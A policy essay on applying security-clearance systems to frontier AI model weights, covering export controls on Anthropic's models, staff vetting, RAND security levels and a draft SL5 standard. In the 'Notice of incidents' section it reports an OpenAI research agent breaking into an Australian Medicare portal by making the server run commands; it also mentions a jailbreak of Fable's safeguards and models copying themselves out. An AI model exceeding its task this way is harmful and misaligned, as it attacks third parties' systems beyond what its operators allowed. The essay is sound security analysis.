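Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order that allows developers to volunteer powerful models for government examination before release. The order directs officials to write a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release it to selected partners.

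Developers do not have to take part. The order expressly bars reading any of its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of models, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). It also imposes no general duty to test models, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

The review measures what a model can do, not how well its developer protects it, so a very dangerous model could complete the process and then be stored on a badly guarded server. The designation might still help allies by identifying the weights most worth protecting. In that respect it resembles a classification marking, but it leads only to a request for access, without the duties that come with a SECRET marking.

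Allies would also have trouble checking the result. The Director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, serve as assessors while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers' money, so they would avoid the conflict of interest that CMMC's private assessors face. Using them would add time and cost, though, and an ally would still rely on an American assessment that it probably could not read.

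Even the list of participants is not fully public. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the National Security Agency's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part. Earlier that month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures and that lawmakers had attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". It is reasonable to keep the details of a company's defences secret, but it is harder to justify concealing which companies have agreed to be checked, and doing so leaves an ally unable to tell a reviewed developer from one that refused.

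### What an ally could use

| Arrangement | Does it bind the developer? | Who sees the result? | Could an ally rely on it for commercial weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Yes, for classified work | DCSA, which can confirm the clearance to allies | No |
| Security terms in a US government contract | Yes, if the developer accepts the contract | The agency that is the customer | Only if the terms cover the weights and the agency shares what it finds |
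| Critical infrastructure programme | Yes, for the secrets it receives | The Department of Homeland Security | No |
| Partnership under NSPM-11 | No | The agencies and the developer | No, without a known standard |
| Review under the June order | No | US security agencies | No, because it tests the model's abilities |

NSPM-11 tells the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing American findings with allies, but those findings concern threats from foreign AI. No provision commits the United States to telling an ally how well American developers protect their models. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other Council on Foreign Relations assessment, thinks the memorandum's central problem is whether people believe the administration will carry it out as written. He was writing mainly about American politics, but an ally would have the same doubt and fewer ways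 to settle it.

Allied governments may have more influence as customers. OpenAI is giving NATO's communications agency access to its advanced cybersecurity models and has partnerships with the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. These agencies could ask for security terms in their contracts. If NATO sent OpenAI anything classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, NATO's rules would require OpenAI to hold a facility clearance. But such terms would most naturally cover the data the customer sends, and a company with many customers would be reluctant to let each of them inspect its data centres.

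With Mythos, Anthropic has done most of the vetting. In early June 2026 it said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in water and healthcare, to its early-access programme for trusted organisations, according to Government Executive. Anthropic therefore decides which foreign organisations to trust with the model, but their governments have no comparable way to decide whether to trust Anthropic with the weights.

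Britain and Australia each have a defence trade treaty with the United States that comes closer to what an ally would need. The treaties, which are separate from the AUKUS exemption, let American companies send certain military items to either country without a licence. The Code provides for marking unclassified items RESTRICTED solely for the purposes of the treaties, presumably so that the receiving country's rules for RESTRICTED material protect them. The marking is removed when the items return to the United States.

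The treaties cover only military items for agreed purposes, so a commercial model would need a new agreement. But they show that two governments can impose security duties on material that neither has classified in the ordinary way. A similar agreement could protect weights that an American developer copied to a data centre in Britain, but it would not cover the original in California unless the United States also agreed to apply the rules at home.

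## Foreign owners and foreign staff at AI developers

To get a facility clearance, a developer would have to tell DCSA about its foreign owners and put cleared US citizens in charge of its security. AI companies may find this harder than most defence contractors do, because they raise money and hire researchers all over the world.

### A Singaporean stake in Anthropic

Anthropic's ownership is fairly easy to examine because the company published a prospectus in October 2026, before listing its shares. Developers that have never offered shares to the public don't have to publish anything comparable.

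Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts Amazon's stake after the listing at about 14.7 percent and the stake of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at about 13.7 percent. These two American companies are the only significant shareholders that Anthropic disclosed. It did not individually name shareholders with less than 5 percent. One of them appears to be GIC, which invests the Singapore government's reserves and has reportedly put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic since 2025.

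DCSA would start with the size of GIC's stake. At the $1.4 trillion valuation expected for the listing, the $4.5 billion GIC paid for its shares would buy about 0.3 percent of the company. The shares have probably gained value since then, and if they were worth three times what GIC paid, the stake would be about 1 percent.

GIC's small stake gives it almost no power at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, enough to outvote GIC and all other ordinary shareholders combined. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, will choose most of the board. DCSA would therefore probably care more about the citizenship and foreign ties of the founders and trustees than about GIC.

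It would also ask whether GIC had negotiated anything besides shares, such as a board observer seat or regular reports on the company's technology. If GIC had not, a board resolution, the mildest FOCI remedy, would probably be enough.

A larger investor could need much stricter treatment. If AI developers were held to the rules for defence contractors, a developer without founder control would need a security control agreement once a foreign state fund bought 10 percent of it and received a board seat.

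But these remedies protect classified information, and the developer's commercial weights are not classified. The fund's director could still attend a board meeting about which data centres hold the weights and who can copy them. The two sides could prevent this by extending the agreement to cover the weights, but DCSA's rules do not require them to.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located".

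Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is why the letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rules do not treat lawful residents, such as green-card holders, as foreign persons. The clearance system is stricter on this point because it normally requires citizenship.

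Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not specify the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the warning about the jailbreak came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

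The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no way to separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reports that a source told Reuters more than 100 companies and institutions had access. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign engineers formally still needed a licence to use it, even though it was less dangerous than Mythos 5 and had more safeguards.

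The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day and kept Mythos 5 limited to selected partners, while working with the government to add more partners. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The officials who deal with allied clearances may therefore have had no say in the controls.

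The letter's legal basis was weakest for customers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review similarly argues that a customer who types a question never sees the weights, but it says access to the weights is probably a release of technology. Export law therefore fits best for the few employees who can copy the weights, which is where an ally would most want control.

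### How allied nationals fared

The first letter applied equally to a British engineer with a British security clearance and to a colleague with a Chinese passport and no clearance. It also cut off people who had helped make Fable safer, including those at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, which had worked with Anthropic before the launch to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

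Accounts conflict on how hard Britain tried to get an exemption. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reported that the British government had lobbied for one. The prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain had made any such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, a Russian summary of the press coverage. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption.

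A reasonable argument against a general British exemption was that Fable was a public product, so the exemption would have given access to anyone who could open an account as a British user. A British passport is little evidence that its holder is trustworthy. The argument is much weaker for people whom an allied government has already investigated.

Access under the June letters depended on a person's employer, regardless of any such investigation. Chatham House noted that the partners approved on 26 June were all American organisations. A Dutch engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 without any clearance, while a cleared Dutch official defending government networks in The Hague had to wait.

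Allies had similar trouble in September, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the administration reversed the policy in October after a British minister lobbied against it.

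American officials do not necessarily distrust British or Dutch clearances. Under AUKUS, they accept British clearances for classified weapons data. But they had agreed no such rule for commercial AI models, and the Commerce Department was acting in a hurry. A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. One such guarantee could exempt holders of allied clearances from orders like the June letter. Washington might still suspend the guarantee in an emergency, but it would at least have to tell the ally.

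### Alternatives to a ban

Companies that work with export-controlled technology have employed foreigners for decades. They commonly use a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see the technology and on what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists the elements the Commerce Department looks for in one: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

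An AI developer would have to adapt the plan. An aircraft maker can address most of the risk by logging who opened which drawing. But an unreleased AI model can produce sensitive information that was never in any file, so Just Security recommends recording employees' prompts and the model's outputs.

American arms export rules already contain a way to recognise an ally's vetting. Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations applies to approved foreign companies whose staff include citizens of other countries. A British company that employs an Indian engineer, for example, may be able to give her unclassified American technical data without separate US approval, and her nationality alone does not rule her out. The company can rely on a security clearance from the British government or screen her for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. In screening her, it would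 look for regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other signs that she might pass the data on.

The section would not directly cover a laboratory in California, but the same test could work there. Just Security combines it with vetting that becomes stricter as an employee's access grows:

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
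|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check of immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking abilities | Review of substantive contacts |
| Copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, assessment of foreign ties and finances, and continuous checks |

The last row describes something like a personnel clearance investigation, and allied governments could help with it as they already do with clearances. A developer that wanted Dutch help vetting a Dutch engineer would need an American agency to ask for it, and the agency's request could go through the vetting help offered in NSPM-11.

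Some cases would still need a licence. The Commerce Department's rules let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without one, but have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while officials decide. For weapons data under the arms rules, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A developer might therefore have to keep Chinese staff off tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

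### Whether nationality should decide

A strict nationality rule has advantages. A company can apply it in minutes from documents it already holds, and an inspector can easily check compliance. A hostile government can threaten a foreign employee's relatives in her home country, and American investigators may be unable to examine the years she spent there. The clearance system relies heavily on citizenship for similar reasons. The weights of a dangerous model could also do more harm than many SECRET documents.

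The main drawback is lost talent. Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Of the China-educated researchers, 72 percent worked at American institutions.

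These figures overstate how many people a ban would exclude, because some foreign-born researchers are now US citizens or permanent residents and some foreign-educated researchers are Americans. No public figures show how many foreign persons each developer employs. Still, a ban could easily push some of the researchers it excluded towards China, which actively recruits them.

The disruption depends mostly on how many jobs the rule covers. At a developer with 3,000 technical staff, half of them foreign persons, barring foreign persons from using unreleased models would stop about 1,500 people from doing much of their work. If only 30 employees could copy the weights and the rule covered only those jobs, it would affect about 15 people. Following RAND's advice to cut the number of people with access to the weights would therefore make strict rules less disruptive as well as making theft harder.

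A nationality rule is also unfair, since it treats two engineers with identical records differently because of their passports. And it is a poor measure of risk. An engineer who became a US citizen last year may have as many relatives in China as a colleague still waiting for a green card, but the rule would exclude only the colleague. If the developer screened for foreign contacts instead, both would answer the same questions.

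A citizenship rule would not have stopped Herman Simm, an Estonian who spied on his own country. A rule that admitted only Americans might have kept Peter Williams, an Australian at an American contractor, away from the exploits he sold. But it would also have excluded every trustworthy Australian, even though the contractor made the exploits partly for allies.

Disclosure law also complicates vetting by conduct. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and get the candidate's written permission. The candidate can also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

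Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state law for a small set of sensitive jobs. Either change would make it easier to investigate a suspected spy without alerting them, but harder for an innocent engineer to find and correct a mistake in her file. An independent official who could read the file and hear her appeal would reduce that risk.

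## A facility clearance for an AI developer, step by step

Suppose a California developer stores the weights of an unreleased model at a rented data centre in Britain. No government grants clearances for a developer's own weights, so this clearance is hypothetical. It follows the steps DCSA takes with the plant in Ohio and changes them where model weights differ from radar drawings.

Two authorities would have to take part, because British inspectors could enter the data centre but not the offices in California, where most of the people who can log in to the model work. American inspectors would have the opposite problem. Each government could therefore clear what is on its own soil and confirm the result to the other. They would need a new agreement, and probably new laws giving inspectors a right of entry.

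### Sponsor and scope

A sponsor normally asks DCSA to clear a company because it needs access to classified information. The developer's model contains none, so the agreement would have to accept another reason for clearance, such as the harm that theft of the model could cause. Either government could then sponsor the developer.

Somebody must also decide which models are dangerous enough to need this level of security. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposed that a task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials set thresholds based on abilities such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning. An ally would want the threshold to be set outside the developer, because a developer that chose for itself could leave an inconvenient model off the list.

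The developer may need a reason to agree. A government could tie cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to a security level, as Thiergart suggested in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Britain could offer these more easily than most rewards, since a new data centre needs both power and permission to build.

The sponsor would then list what the clearance covers. For the radar, the contract does this. For the model, the list would include at least:

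- every stored copy of the weights, including checkpoints, the copies that a training run saves so that it can resume after a fault
- the encryption keys that make the stored weights readable
- the training code and the methods it contains
- everyone who can copy the weights, change the software around them or enter the rooms where they run
- the data centre's operator, any cloud company, and the suppliers of chips and their built-in software

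A 90-day training run that saved a checkpoint every four hours would produce 540 copies if nobody deleted any.

Training code is harder to protect than weights, because a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines long, as Thiergart pointed out. RAND (2026) has extended its work on securing weights to algorithms. The developer could reduce the problem by keeping its training code in California and sending Britain only the weights and the software needed to run them.

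### What a level would mean

The American and British authorities would need a shared standard that both could read. This rules out some of what Washington now uses, including the White House's framework for examining new models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* reported in August 2026 that the White House would keep that framework secret.

In 2024, RAND published the best-known scale of security for AI model weights, after interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 ways to steal them, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop.

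| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual criminals, or capable groups that give the target low priority |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacking gangs, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-backed hacking groups |
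| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The strongest intelligence services, with large teams working on one target |

Inspectors can check locks and logs, but they can't directly observe which attackers a system would stop, so RAND lists security measures for each level. The SL3 measures include NIST SP 800-171, whose 110 requirements are the basis of CMMC Level 2, and eventually CMMC Level 3. But RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so the two governments would have to turn them into a standard they could enforce.

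They would also find it hard to choose a level. The best-defended developers may be able to reach SL3, but it is designed to stop criminals and insiders, while Britain would worry most about a foreign intelligence service. SL5 is designed to stop such a service, but in 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to get there. The unreleased model in Britain would be easier to protect until its release, because the public would not need access to it before then.

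Public estimates of developers' actual levels are few and fairly old. On 30 May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She based this on her own dealings with the companies, none of which had published its level. Arnold cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI that found serious weaknesses at every stage of model development, including vulnerability to attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. Thiergart and Arnold both want stronger security, and outsiders can't check the evidence. Developers may have improved their security considerably since then, but attackers also have better AI tools.

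A workable scheme would probably begin at SL3 and state which attackers that level is meant to stop. It could add a higher level once someone has shown that a developer can meet it.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the group's standard. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of anything published.

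It builds on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. The developer would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. There, the weights would run in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, where only tested and digitally signed software could operate. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow any theft. At one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take about 185 days to leave (16 trillion bits divided by one million per second).

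The limit would slow the developer too, so the draft requires encrypted physical media for larger transfers between enclaves. New versions of the model would travel from California to Britain on disks, much as SECRET drawings travel by diplomatic courier.

For the buildings, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US rules for secure rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier. The rules ban wireless devices and allow windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, and shielding keeps electronic signals from leaking out. Guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. Weights on running computers would presumably fall under the five-minute rule.

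The draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the rooms, a change that an ally could hardly accept. *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* cites a separate American standard for approving the government's secure rooms and for their "reciprocal use". A British official should approve the rooms at the data centre in Britain, and could apply British building rules if the two governments agreed that those rules protected the weights about as well.

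The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary employees to SenL-5 for those who have custody of the weights:

- Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and references.
- The company screens staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.
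- SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, while those at SenL-5 also accept restrictions after they leave.
- Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be SenL-5.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough against such an attacker and that governments may have to help. Under the British scheme, the British authorities could help by investigating data-centre staff as they would for a personnel clearance.

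Developers would find these rules burdensome. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart herself said that American clearances were too slow for the industry, that strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers would not move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, but every room from which someone could access the network would have to meet the secure-room rules, and most researchers would need an escort while inside.

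No authority could honestly certify a developer at SL5 on the basis of this draft, because it covers only measures that take years to prepare and some of the necessary hardware is not commercially available. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to keep the model's memory isolated, and that chip makers' security claims do not cover physical attacks.

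### Inspecting the data centre

The British inspectors would probably begin with familiar data-centre standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) compared these standards with the needs of AI training. It concluded that they work well for the environments they were written for but were not designed for training frontier models, and it identified six main gaps.

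| Area | Problem for an inspector |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | Most data moves between chips inside the centre, while ordinary defences watch what enters and leaves |
| Management systems | Small controllers start, update and configure the machines, so an intruder who takes them over can spread across the whole cluster |
| Hardware and its built-in software | A few suppliers dominate, which leaves buyers little power to demand changes |
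| Checkpoints | Each one is a portable copy of the model, but the standards say too little about guarding it |
| Detection and response | Monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a run to investigate wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security and stray signals | Few standards outside classified work require enough protection against eavesdropping on equipment |

Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs something different. Operators should treat checkpoint stores and management networks as among their most sensitive systems, and plan for specific incidents such as stolen weights or sabotaged training. The inspectors could turn this advice into a checklist.

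The think tank studied centres with one owner and one user. The centre in Britain is rented, so its operator's staff might control the doors, the power and some of the management systems. If other customers shared the building, the inspectors would have to check that none of them could reach the developer's machines.

The system changes too often for a checklist to be enough, so the inspectors should also hire a skilled team to try to steal a harmless file of the same size from the same machines. They could test a sample of chips before installation, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend, to see whether each rejects unsigned software. In California, American inspectors would examine the developer's staff, code and remote connections. Each government could send an observer to the other's inspection, as allies already can in some Pentagon assessments of foreign companies.

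### What the confirmation would say

NATO's form for confirming a clearance gives a level and a few ticked boxes. Britain would need more than this from the American authority. A useful confirmation might read:

> We confirm that the company protects the model named above at Security Level 3, which is designed to stop criminal groups and insiders but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Our finding covers all copies of the weights held in California, the encryption keys, the training code and remote access to the site in Britain. It does not cover the company's earlier models or copies held by customers. Our inspectors last visited on 4 May, applied the second edition of the agreed standard and found three serious weaknesses. The company has corrected two and must correct the third by 1 August. Forty-one people, all of whom we have vetted, can start a transfer of the weights, and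 a second person must approve each transfer. We looked for signs of intruders and found none, but we cannot confirm that nobody has copied the weights. This confirmation expires on 4 November, and we will tell you within 24 hours if we suspend it or learn of a suspected theft.

The British authority would send a similar statement about the data centre. Both statements would give the date of the last inspection and say whether problems remained, which the NATO form does not, but they would leave out the details of any weakness. A company might object that a leak of even the number of weaknesses could embarrass it, so the two authorities would need to keep the statements confidential.

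### Monitoring a model in constant use

Rules for classified documents are written for items that can be put away, but a running model stays in the memory of many chips at once. If one working copy took up 16 chips, for example, 8,000 chips running the model would hold 500 copies. Keeping an inventory of those copies by hand would not be feasible, so the inspectors would have to rely on automatic records and check that nobody could alter them.

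The chips could supply some of the evidence. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to prove cryptographically what it is and which software it started up with. This is called remote attestation, and an inspector can check it mathematically, unlike a company official's signed attestation. It would help show that a chip was running approved software, but not that the software was safe or that no employee had photographed a screen.

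Need to know also works differently for a model, because an employee can learn from its answers without seeing the weights. The clearance should therefore separate permission to query the model from permission to copy it. Automated agents are harder to cover, because an agent may send thousands of queries overnight and can't sign a non-disclosure agreement or be fired for breaking one. The employee who starts an agent could be held responsible for it, provided the system recorded who started it and limited what it could access.

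The SL5 draft requires AI-written experiments to run in confined areas outside the weight enclaves. It also recognises that a model might try to copy itself out or sabotage research, but leaves measures aimed specifically at these risks to later editions.

If the developer updated the model every month, inspectors would miss about a dozen versions between annual inspections, and about 32 at DCSA's recent average of one review every 2.7 years. The authorities could still cover these versions by approving the computer system the model runs on, just as DCSA approves a system without approving each file on it. A new version would inherit the approval if it ran on the same machines under the same controls.

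Some changes would still need a new review. The developer should have to report a new site, a new chip or cloud supplier, a change to the limit on outgoing data, or a sharp increase in the number of people who can copy the weights. A large jump in the model's abilities should also trigger a review, because a model adequately protected at SL3 in January might need SL4 by June. The agreement should define these triggers in advance instead of leaving the decision to the company.

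### Notice of incidents

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The case shows how long a developer's warning can take to reach a foreign government, although nobody stole a model.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. Without an account or password, the agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister,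 Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email until the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident about nine days after the email arrived, roughly 92 days after the break-in.

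Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the company's delay. He said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

A security agreement would have required the American authorities to immediately report the loss of a Dutch radar drawing, but only because the Dutch government had entrusted the drawing to them. Australia had not entrusted anything to OpenAI, and the files were on an Australian server, so even a full set of security agreements between the United States and Australia would not have required a warning.

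The new agreement could close this gap by covering harm that a developer's model does to others as well as theft from the developer. A duty to report at once could have removed at least 29 days of delay between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and a direct line to the national authority could have removed most of the nine days that followed. The reporting duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident. To shorten that period, the clearance would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they are running.

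In the British example, the developer might have 24 hours to tell the American authority about any suspected copying of the weights, or any confirmed break-in by one of its agents. The American authority would have another 24 hours to tell Britain and any other government affected. The data-centre operator would report to the British authority on the same terms. Some early reports would be false alarms, so a company should not lose its clearance for making one. Otherwise it might wait until it was certain, and a thief could use that time to set up the stolen model elsewhere.

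### Withdrawing the clearance

If the developer missed its deadline for fixing a serious weakness, the American authority could suspend the clearance and tell Britain. Only security failings should justify suspension, not a contract dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

Withdrawing the developer's clearance would have less effect than withdrawing a contractor's in Ohio. A contractor that loses its clearance must give up its classified documents, but the developer owns the weights, so it would keep them and could continue running the model in California. The sponsor would need some other penalty, such as ending the cheap electricity or barring the model from government contracts.

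The agreement could go further for the copy in Britain by letting the British authority order the developer to shut down the model there and destroy the encryption keys held in the country. Without the keys, the files left on the disks would be unreadable. The order would not affect a copy that somebody had already taken in readable form.

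## Does the argument for extending the system to AI hold?

The imagined clearance for a model in Britain took for granted that each government would report honestly on the sites it inspected. Allies assume this, and three other things, whenever they accept one another's clearances. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer's home state can bind the developer to security rules and inspect it.
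2. The home state's authority can judge whether the developer's security would stop the attackers that matter.
3. The authority can pass on its finding in a form an ally understands.
4. The home state has reason to report truthfully, and the ally can respond if it does not.

Therefore the ally may rely on the finding without inspecting the developer itself.

Whether the premises are true depends partly on how the allies would use the finding. The table compares three possible uses. When the weights are abroad, the host country takes the home state's place in the argument, so the United States may be the one relying on Britain's assurance.

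| Use | Who guards the weights | Who relies on the finding | What the relying state can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage abroad: an American developer keeps weights in Britain | A data centre under British inspection | The United States | New models and updates |
| Foreign evaluators: a British government body holds an unreleased American model | The evaluators themselves | The United States | The next model |
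| Security treaty: each party must keep its own developers' weights secure | Each developer, under its own government's inspection | Every other party | Nothing, because it shared nothing |

### Power over the developer

Britain could give its inspectors the right to enter data centres on its soil, and it already controls its own evaluators. A treaty would be harder to carry out because it would depend on each government's power over private companies that may not want inspectors.

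In June 2026, the US government showed that it can impose binding orders on an AI developer within hours when it placed export controls on Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown called the controls an unprecedented step, taken through orders aimed at a single company. But the orders governed who could use the models and did not give inspectors a right to see how Anthropic stored the weights.

Regular US government testing of AI models depends on developers' consent. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving a Commerce Department centre early access to their models. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent legal standing. The centre and the White House's voluntary review both test what models can do, not how well developers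 guard them.

According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under a published law. Britain has no equivalent powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. It also notes that most leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction.

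A treaty could fix this by requiring each party to pass the necessary laws. NATO already expects its members to have the legal power to inspect contractors. But a government may pass the law and then hire too few inspectors, and DCSA's backlog shows that this can happen without bad faith. An ally should therefore ask how many developers the authority has inspected, and when, before it treats a new law as evidence of security.

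The home state could also take over security itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the US would lead a partnership with allies and companies to build advanced AI. The partnership's computing clusters would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would be in charge of physical, computer and staff security. Vetting can cover an employee's finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and a researcher may need permission to attend a conference abroad. According to the proposal, such rules would severely affect recruitment and slow research. Allies would also lose some assurance, because the American government would be reporting on its own work instead of a company's.

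### Security against intelligence services

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was not yet a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract its weights. He contrasted this with encryption, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Researchers had already recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

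Defences may have improved since April 2025, but the SL5 standard is still a draft. If an authority told an ally that a public model was safe from the strongest intelligence services, it would be claiming more than it could know.

This rules out the most reassuring finding but still allows a modest one, like the SL3 confirmation imagined for the model in Britain. But SL3 is not designed to stop foreign intelligence services, which are probably the main reason an ally would want a security treaty.

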